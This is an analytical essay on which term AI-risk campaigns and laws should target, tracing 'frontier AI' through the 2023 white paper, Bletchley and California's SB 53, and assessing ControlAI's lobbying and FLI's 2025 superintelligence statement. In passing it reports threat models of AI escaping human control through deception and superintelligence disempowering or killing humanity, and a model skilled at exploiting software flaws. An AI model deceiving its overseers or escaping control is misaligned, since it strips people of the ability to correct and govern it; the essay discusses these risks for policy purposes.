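# Should AI-risk campaigns target superintelligence, AGI or frontier AI?

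## How governments and companies came to speak of "frontier AI"

Campaigns against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask governments to restrict a particular kind of AI system, which is the campaign's target. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), three non-profit groups that warn of human extinction from AI, target superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly all thinking. Governments and most AI companies speak of "frontier AI" when they discuss rules. Several companies say they are trying to build a third kind, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which lies between the two.

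The choice of term has practical effects because a statutory definition determines which systems a law covers and what an agency may enforce, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*. Courts may also read the term in its ordinary sense, even where experts meant something narrower. A poorly chosen definition can undermine a rule. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade.

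The choice of target affects who will sign. A minister who would back rules on existing products may refuse to sign a document about a machine that sounds like fiction. It also affects whether anyone can tell if a law is working, because an inspector has to be able to recognise what the law forbids.

### What the three terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AGI means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ widely. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

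Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is frontier AI because it is among the best models anyone can use. It will stop being frontier AI once rival models are much better. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a frontier system, but GPT-4 is no longer one. Whether Fable 5.2 is also AGI depends on the definition. A 2023 paper by Jonas Schuett and colleagues required only human-level performance or better "across a wide range of cognitive task[s]", and one could argue that Fable 5.2 qualifies. OpenAI's definition from the same year, "generally smarter than humans", is harder to meet. Superintelligence is a much higher standard still, and a model that does worse than a good specialist at ordinary professional work does not meet it.

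So a model can lose frontier status when other models improve. Their progress would not affect whether it counts as AGI or superintelligence, because those are measured against human ability.

### From a white paper to Bletchley Park

Before it took on its present meaning, "frontier AI" meant roughly "cutting-edge AI". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, traces it to 2018, when *China Daily* reported a Chinese science minister's plans for "frontier AI-related science issues" and a trade magazine credited China with leading "frontier AI research". The *Oxford English Dictionary* similarly defines the adjective "frontier" as pioneering and innovative.

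*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper of July 2023 (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), made danger part of the term's meaning. It applied "frontier AI" to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The 24 authors came from think tanks, universities, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that such models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

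The paper's contributors did not entirely agree on how to define frontier AI. Some preferred to leave out the reference to danger and define frontier development as work that pushes at the edge of AI capabilities, whatever the risk turns out to be. Under that definition, a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer count as frontier AI once three competitors had overtaken it, though it would still count under the definition that refers to danger. The disagreement has not really been settled, and official texts since then have used definitions closer to one or the other.

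Companies took up the term within weeks. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims included safety research, sharing best practices and informing policymakers (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Confino (2023) described it in *Fortune* as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" (*Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). The Forum defined frontier models in relative terms, as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (quoted in IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*), which taken literally covers only models that do not exist yet.

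The British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining that the new name referred to capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". As Making Science Public noticed, that wording follows a July blog post that three of the white paper's authors wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group.

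The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a text at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration places "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which it defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that could do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

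This definition differs from the white paper's in two ways. It includes some narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out because they thought more targeted rules could deal with, for example, a model built to find toxic compounds. It also defines general-purpose frontier models by capability alone, whether or not a given model might be dangerous. Risks appear only after this definition, and they include intentional misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The words AGI, superintelligence and extinction do not appear in the declaration.

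On the second day, a smaller group also backed joint testing of next-generation models. The UK government (2023) listed its members as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. The shared term had been enough to win China's support for a description of the problem, which is much easier to endorse than a testing procedure.

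### Why the term suited officials and companies

The term appeals partly because frontier models already exist, so an official can ask to see one and a laboratory can test it. Terms for future systems are at a disadvantage, because perceiving a technology as speculative can delay action on it, even when the perception is wrong. The Institute for Law & AI therefore leaned towards terms such as "foundation model", which have present-day examples and set no limit on what later versions might do. "Frontier AI" has both features. The Effective Altruism Forum post similarly predicted that "superintelligence" would strike many non-specialists as science fiction, and noted that "frontier" had a good record in Washington, from Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act.

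Regulators can also define "frontier AI" by the amount of computation used in training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one simple option, covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount, for example 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps, or FLOP). Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but developers know the figure before training starts, different inspectors will get the same result, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules.

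The term's breadth also made political agreement easier. A government worried about terrorists using chatbots and one worried about systems escaping control can both sign a text about frontier AI without deciding which of them is right. Neither has to believe that superintelligence is possible. Someone who expects progress to stall next year can still accept that the best current models should be tested.

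Lawmakers still use the term "frontier AI". California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the act made California the first US state to regulate frontier developers directly, and its threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example two years earlier. New York followed in December 2025 with its own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act.

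At the federal level, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies must build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and use it to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". California also uses the word "frontier", but bases its definition on the amount of computation used to train a model.

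### The objections, and how well they hold up

One complaint about the term "frontier AI" is that its boundary moves. It does, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves called frontier AI "a dynamic category". The problem this causes depends on how a law draws the line. Under a purely relative definition, a model drops out of coverage when better ones arrive, although it is no less dangerous than before and more people probably have access to it. Under a fixed computing threshold, increasingly capable models can fall below the line. Suppose, to use a round number, that training methods became twice as efficient every year. After three years a developer could match the abilities of today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, one eighth as many, and would have no obligations to the regulator. Someone could also take an openly released model from just under the threshold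 and train it further.

Most of these problems have workable answers. Legislators can tie the threshold to a formula that lowers it as efficiency improves, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, or add light duties for open models somewhat below it. They can let an expert agency revise a list of dangerous capabilities. Or they can test the models directly, as the executive order does, though outsiders cannot check where the line is if the benchmark is classified. All of these approaches need regular updates, and the history of the export rules suggests that governments make them late. Still, many rules need revising, and a moving boundary has the advantage, for anyone worried about future systems, of covering them without a new law.

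The second complaint is that "frontier" flatters the companies it describes. The word evokes explorers and pioneers, and the companies chose it for the name of their own trade body. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024), published in *AI and Ethics*, calls for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) connects the metaphor with land grabs and gold rushes, and warns that talk of open territory has long served as "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". Before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation who took part in it, said the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", using a term that OpenAI had coined.

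Stilgoe was wrong about the term's origin, given its uses from 2018, but he had a point about the companies' influence, since their employees helped write the definition that the British government later echoed. Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture, meaning rules coming to favour the industry they govern, among the risks of their own proposal. The best reply is that the word "frontier" also singles these companies out for duties. The Bletchley signatories gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and California's law places obligations on them because they are at the frontier. Showing that the word itself has weakened any rule would require comparing similar proposals under different labels, which the argument from connotation does not do.

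Critics now call talk of superintelligence hype, but the milder term "frontier AI" drew the same charge in 2023. Stilgoe also called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary", and the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, mocked the focus on "'god-like' Frontier AI".

The third objection matters most to the groups that want a legal ban on developing a kind of AI. The term "frontier AI" doesn't specify a point at which development should stop, because there is always a frontier, however advanced AI becomes. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that Britain convened the summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", which assumes that development will continue. ControlAI gives a similar reason for refusing softer terms.

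A defender of the term "frontier AI" can answer that the stopping point belongs in the rule and need not be in the name of what is regulated. Anderljung and colleagues included stopping points: regulators might license development as well as release, some risk assessments should end in a decision not to deploy, and developers should avoid training models that they expect to have dangerous capabilities. The proposals of June 2026 described the technology in similar terms but differed on whether the government could stop a release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) found that OpenAI's federal blueprint required government testing before release but did not let the testers block a release, and that a company could go ahead if they missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail.

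That answer is logically sound, but it describes what governments have done less well. California's legislature passed a stronger frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, is "much narrower" and relies on transparency, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The 2026 executive order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits for developing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Supporters of a limit can put one into a frontier law, but they have to win that argument separately, after everyone has agreed on the term "frontier AI".

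## ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence and its reasons

ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence grew out of an argument that was mostly about AGI. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues made this argument in *The Compendium* (2024), a long online document for people with no technical background. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and Alfour also advises ControlAI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

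The argument starts with the race to build AGI. AI companies believe that whoever builds it first will gain extreme power. Big technology firms back them, and governments will soon join in. Progress depends more on resources than on new scientific ideas, so the race can continue as long as somebody funds it. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would show where progress must stop. Once AI can do every task a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research. It then quickly becomes superintelligent, and eventually powerful enough to be compared to a god. People could not control such a system, and it would reshape the world without caring whether they survived, much as humans have wiped out other species without meaning to harm them.

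Two of these steps look weaker than the rest. The jump from AGI to superintelligence might be slow if resources limit progress more than ideas do, because a million automated researchers would mostly add ideas. Leahy and Alfour have since put more weight on better algorithms, which makes a fast jump more plausible. The last step relies on the comparison with extinct species. Some early readers complained that this was not a detailed argument, and the authors said they were working on it.

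*The Compendium* also used its terms loosely. It was announced as an argument about extinction risk from AGI, and its summary first defines AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence. A few paragraphs later, the summary sets a lower bar, counting AI as AGI once it can do everything a person can do on a computer, and superintelligence comes after that. The front page used neither term and warned of "smarter-than-human AIs". Leahy discussed the document on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), where the segment on superintelligence took up about 14 minutes of more than an hour and three-quarters.

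ControlAI uses all three terms on its web page *The Race to AGI*. It says that AGI leads to superintelligence, that superintelligence leads to "godlike" AI, and that the remedy is institutions with the authority to regulate "frontier AI research". This is more consistent than it looks, because the terms mark points along one path. But if AGI turns into superintelligence quickly, a law that applies only once superintelligence exists applies too late. Governments would have to stop companies earlier, while their systems were still frontier AI.

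MIRI's framing is simpler. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book's concern is AI "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book Review*. The reviewer shares that concern and thinks people can "probably muddle through" anything less. This target is easier to explain than the one in *The Compendium* because it clearly excludes today's chatbots. However, it describes a finished system, and a ban has to apply while people are still building one.

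### Why ControlAI names superintelligence

ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence mainly because it thinks the worst risks are concentrated there. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as systems able to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", and expect any policy that does not target it directly to fail. That follows if the worst risks are concentrated in superintelligence. But someone who worries just as much about engineered pandemics, or about a company using AI to seize power, has no reason to wait for superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour quote warnings about both dangers in the same article.

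ControlAI also thinks that a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. A ban would require large sacrifices, so officials will look for something less demanding, and ControlAI believes they will stick with a ban only if they clearly understand the extinction risk. It cites environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone who felt warmly about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power.

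One criticism is that this focus loses too much support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* warns that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", while anger at AI executives is much more widespread. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable gives it priority over democratic governance, corporate accountability and the environment. ControlAI could accept the first point and reply that it would rather have fewer supporters if they understand the problem.

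The problem is that supporters can adopt the word "superintelligence" and still want less than a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the push in Parliament through ControlAI. In an interview for *Fortune* (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*), she said success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails", but she did not mention a ban.

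ControlAI also targets superintelligence because a ban on it would leave useful AI alone. For the same reason, it opposes a ban on new datacenters in the United States, which many people worried about AI support. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would get around a datacenter ban by improving their algorithms, using existing datacenters, or building abroad. They point out that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. They also argue that China would carry on, so the United States would give up an advantage for nothing.

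Here they introduce the idea of ASI precursors, meaning the tools, techniques and resources critical to building superintelligence. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone. But they think countries should restrict precursors only together, under an agreement that takes effect once enough countries have joined, because precursors are also useful for medicine, business and war. The penalties they suggest include export controls on countries that build datacenters above a certain level, and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economy.

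ControlAI's plan would also restrict useful AI. Leahy and Alfour count computing power and "the AI systems currently in circulation", including the best current models, as precursors to superintelligence. In an appeal to donors, ControlAI accepts that a ban would at a minimum slow general-purpose AI significantly and mean giving up some economic and military advantages. Inspectors enforcing the plan would spend most of their time on chips, datacenters and frontier models, as they would under a strict frontier-AI law. The difference is that ControlAI has said in advance that the inspections are meant to prevent superintelligence.

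### What the companies mean by superintelligence

The remaining reason is that companies say they are building superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Alibaba, and accuse Anthropic of using "euphemisms".

OpenAI fits the description well. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up a team there in 2023 to work on safe superintelligence. By autumn 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (Salim, 2024, *What is AI superintelligence?*), and Sutskever had raised a billion dollars for his own start-up to work on safe superintelligence.

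Other companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, add an adjective to "superintelligence". Meta promises "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each user with their own goals. Microsoft prefers "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. Neither description requires a machine that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. *Book Review* dismisses Meta's version as "the hype thing", a way to sell advertising on smart glasses.

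Anthropic largely avoids the word "superintelligence" and speaks of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Calling this phrase a euphemism is a bit harsh, because genius is still a human standard and the phrase could describe a strong form of AGI. However, millions of geniuses working together at high speed would probably be superintelligent as a group.

These statements help a campaigner in a first meeting with an MP, because it is hard to dismiss superintelligence as fiction when some of the richest companies in the world have announced that they want to build it. But the announcements don't show that any company is close to succeeding. Critics who regard such talk as marketing can accept that every quotation is real and still dismiss the idea. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes that case about AGI, noting that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied the term to $100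 billion in profits.

The way companies use the word "superintelligence" is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a law. If it comes to mean a clever assistant in a pair of glasses, a ban on superintelligence will sound absurd to people who own those glasses, and a court that reads the word in its ordinary sense may apply the ban to the wrong products. The companies that give ControlAI its credibility are also making the word less precise. A bill can fix this with a careful definition, but a slogan or headline has no room for one.

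### The briefings and the statement

ControlAI started in October 2023 and first ran three short campaigns, on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that it did this to attract initial funding. It then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, tried what he calls "traditional methods" first, and found it hard to tell what difference they made. A commenter on his post called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge, and ControlAI maintains that the campaign was sincere. A group that fears extinction will always invite that suspicion if it campaigns about deepfakes. ControlAI no longer invites it, because since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence.

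ControlAI emails lawmakers, briefs them in person, and asks them to sign a short statement. It says in one account that this work began in September 2024 and in another that it began in November. When it showed its draft to parliamentary staff and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to Alfour, policy experts had also warned that politicians could not hear about superintelligence. By February 2026, 112 UK lawmakers had signed.

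So the objection that superintelligence sounds like science fiction is wrong in its strongest form. Some politicians may not mind the association. A member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, reported that the host of a briefing in the European Parliament opened it with a line from *The Terminator*, and the member added, "It was not a joke." The association may still have put off some lawmakers, since nobody knows how many of those who declined would have signed something that sounded more ordinary.

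The statement that the 112 lawmakers signed is milder than the campaign's goal. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK opens with the experts' warning about extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and names superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. It then calls on the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That last phrase is close to a definition of frontier AI. A lawmaker could sign because they fear superintelligence, want rules for current chatbots, or think the government should keep its promises.

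Press coverage has made the campaign's target even less clear. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* mentioned superintelligence only in the text, not in the headline. Ahmed, in *Fortune*, first called the danger artificial general intelligence and then "superintelligence" in the next paragraph, as if the two were the same.

ControlAI has since asked for more. In its campaign statement for Germany, it calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, saying that many AI systems are benign but "Superintelligent AI is not". In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to prevent superintelligence, Out-Law News reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

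### What the signatures are worth

One reader of Alfour's post objected that only about 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader then looked up five signatories at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI, or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or datacenters. Meanwhile, 33 MPs had backed a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots, unrelated to extinction. Perhaps many MPs dislike AI and will sign most things that criticise it.

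Another reader said that getting lawmakers' attention may be enough when the action has no downside for them, such as signing a vague statement, but that they have to be convinced before they will stop somebody from making a lot of money.

Alfour replied that his critic had missed the point, which was that politicians had taken up a subject experts said they would not touch. He also cited two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic answered that the Lords debate five to ten issues every working day. Alfour's broader defence is that signatures are an early step in a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

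Alfour is right about the experts, but as the critic says, this shows little about whether Parliament would pass a ban. The best evidence that the campaign has moved beyond signatures is an amendment that ControlAI helped draft and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of datacenters or AI systems in an emergency. But superintelligence has a secondary role in the amendment. The power depends on the harm, such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure, and the minister must consider superintelligence in a report on possible causes.

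That account of the amendment comes from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. The post compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and is the most systematic attempt to judge it. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and ask for criticism.

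They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. They calculate that the briefings took sixteen months, and conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate among the campaigns they compare, on an issue that few people in Parliament had heard of. About three staff did the briefings, and roughly half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar approach, took about five and a half years to reach 246 parliamentarians.

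The result depends on what one counts. If one counts only MPs, ControlAI gained about 46 in sixteen months, or roughly three a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 in a year, more than twice as fast, but its cause was already popular and its leaders were well connected. The paper also rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, in the same class as backing specific legislation. That seems generous for a statement asking the government to do what it had promised.

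Their best example of success is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign that began in 2005 and won a binding climate law in three and a half years. Its success is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's view that environmentalism failed through lack of focus. But it supports the narrower claim that a specific demand helps, because Friends of the Earth asked for one law and could say what it should contain.

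None of this isolates the effect of the word "superintelligence". ControlAI changed its subject, its method and its demands at about the same time, and a personal briefing may matter far more than anything in the statement. The eight comparison campaigns dealt with climate change, Europe, global poverty and Palestine rather than AI. PauseAI's British branch got 63 UK politicians to sign an open letter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, but the branch is a largely volunteer group that also organises protests, so the difference between its total and ControlAI's is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

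A fair comparison would need a campaign about "frontier AI" with the same kind of staff, the same briefings and an equally mild request, and there hasn't been one. ControlAI could approximate this by randomly assigning lawmakers it has not yet contacted to one of two statements and seeing which gets more signatures. The statements would differ only in whether they name superintelligence or frontier AI as the threat. This test would not show which group of signatories would be more likely to vote for a ban.

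## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, its critics and the polls

ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a text about superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is one sentence long and open to everyone to sign. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". A preamble welcomes innovative AI tools and uses the strict definition of superintelligence, which covers "essentially all cognitive tasks".

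FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), used a looser definition, describing AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Companies would probably meet that definition sooner, since a system could meet it and still do the remaining tasks badly.

FLI's earlier open letter, published in March 2023, instead asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model available. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for a specific law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 statement between the two. He refused to sign the pause letter, and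 thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He signed the new statement because, as he reads it, companies could keep building ordinary AI and would have to stop only when a project could plausibly produce superintelligence.

### Who signed, and why they could agree

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

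The heads of the leading AI companies were not among the names that FLI publicised. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction, which committed them to very little. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names two AI executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and mentions researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

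About 800 prominent people signed, according to a signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The public could sign too, and the total passed 15,000 on the first day and neared 65,000 within weeks. By June 2026, FLI's list of its open letters showed 134,015 signatures. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, but that count may be older. Both totals are tiny compared with the population of a large country, so the range of well-known names is better evidence of what the wording achieved.

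Hardin collected the signatories' reasons, which differ a great deal. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and said this is what big technology companies mean by superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, wrote only about AGI. The signatories also disagreed about the long run. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary, while Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

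A short text about a future system makes this kind of agreement easier, because nobody has to give up a product they already use and each signatory needs only one reason to object. The two conditions also help, since Moore can expect that nobody will ever meet them while Bengio can hope that somebody will. The term "frontier AI" had a similar effect at Bletchley Park, where governments with different worries endorsed one description of the problem. In both cases the agreement covered very little, and it might not hold if a proposal specified who would inspect which datacenters.

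### How critics read the statement

Some readers took the statement as an attack on AI in general, even though its preamble praises AI tools. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan had also said he did not expect even AGI soon, so a ban on superintelligence would stop nothing Krishnan cared about for years. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post likewise saw the statement as an excuse to "stomp on" AI more or less forever. Comments by Gordon-Levitt and Wolfsthal suggest that some supporters also lost sight of the difference between superintelligence and AI in general.

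Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had a more substantial objection. He argued that any policy that put the statement into practice "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with enormous power. He worried most about the demand for proof of safety, since he could not see how researchers could continue the work needed to provide it. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed that its conditions were meant to win over people like Ball.

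The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people discover that others share their concern before anyone drafts a plan. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison works for a petition, but Ball was right that the details would be harder here, since inspectors could find children in factories and nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence.

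### Is superintelligence hype?

Other critics think the whole subject distracts from harm that AI already does. They say campaigners take companies' claims about their products at face value, which amounts to free advertising. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a commentary in 2023 called *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a fuller case in their book *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that predictions of salvation and of doom both make the technology sound more powerful than it is.

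Companies have a motive to exaggerate. On the day OpenAI released its Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI".

Campaigners reply that warning of extinction is an unlikely way to sell software. The signatory writing for RUSI says that the heads of the leading companies acknowledged this risk many times, but now prefer to "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. If fear were good marketing, they would presumably talk about the risk more.

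Some of the warnings also come from people who have given up their jobs. Common Dreams reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low. These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but people in a small field can still share a mistake.

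The models of late 2026 have weakened the hype argument, because it is no longer plausible that the companies are selling something that barely works. When FLI released its statement, the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of the freelance projects in a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) recounts that Anthropic has since built Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software that the company at first restricted it to vetted defenders. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

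But a critic can accept all of this and still doubt that superintelligence is near, because rapid progress on software tasks may not carry over to everything people do. Mythos also gives the critics a new argument. It was dangerous enough to restrict while still far from superintelligence, so someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks has good reason to target frontier AI.

The claim about distraction is harder to test. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. That suggests campaigns about loss of control address the less common worry. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so evidently many people have both worries. FLI also works with the state of Florida on harm from companion chatbots. But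 lawmakers have limited time, so superintelligence could still crowd out another issue. Showing that it had would require finding a bill it displaced.

### What the polls asked

Public buy-in is one of the conditions for lifting FLI's proposed ban, so FLI released a survey with the statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. These roughly match AGI and superintelligence, but the descriptions used neither term.

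In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe and controllable, and 57% said the same of expert-level AI. The share who wanted nobody ever to develop the technology was also higher for superhuman AI (30%) than for expert-level AI (17%). But an immediate pause on "advanced AI" until developers prove it safe had 64% support, equal to the opposition to superhuman AI, even though "advanced AI" is a broader target.

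Tegmark summarised the survey by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The remaining 95% include roughly 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and some who were undecided.

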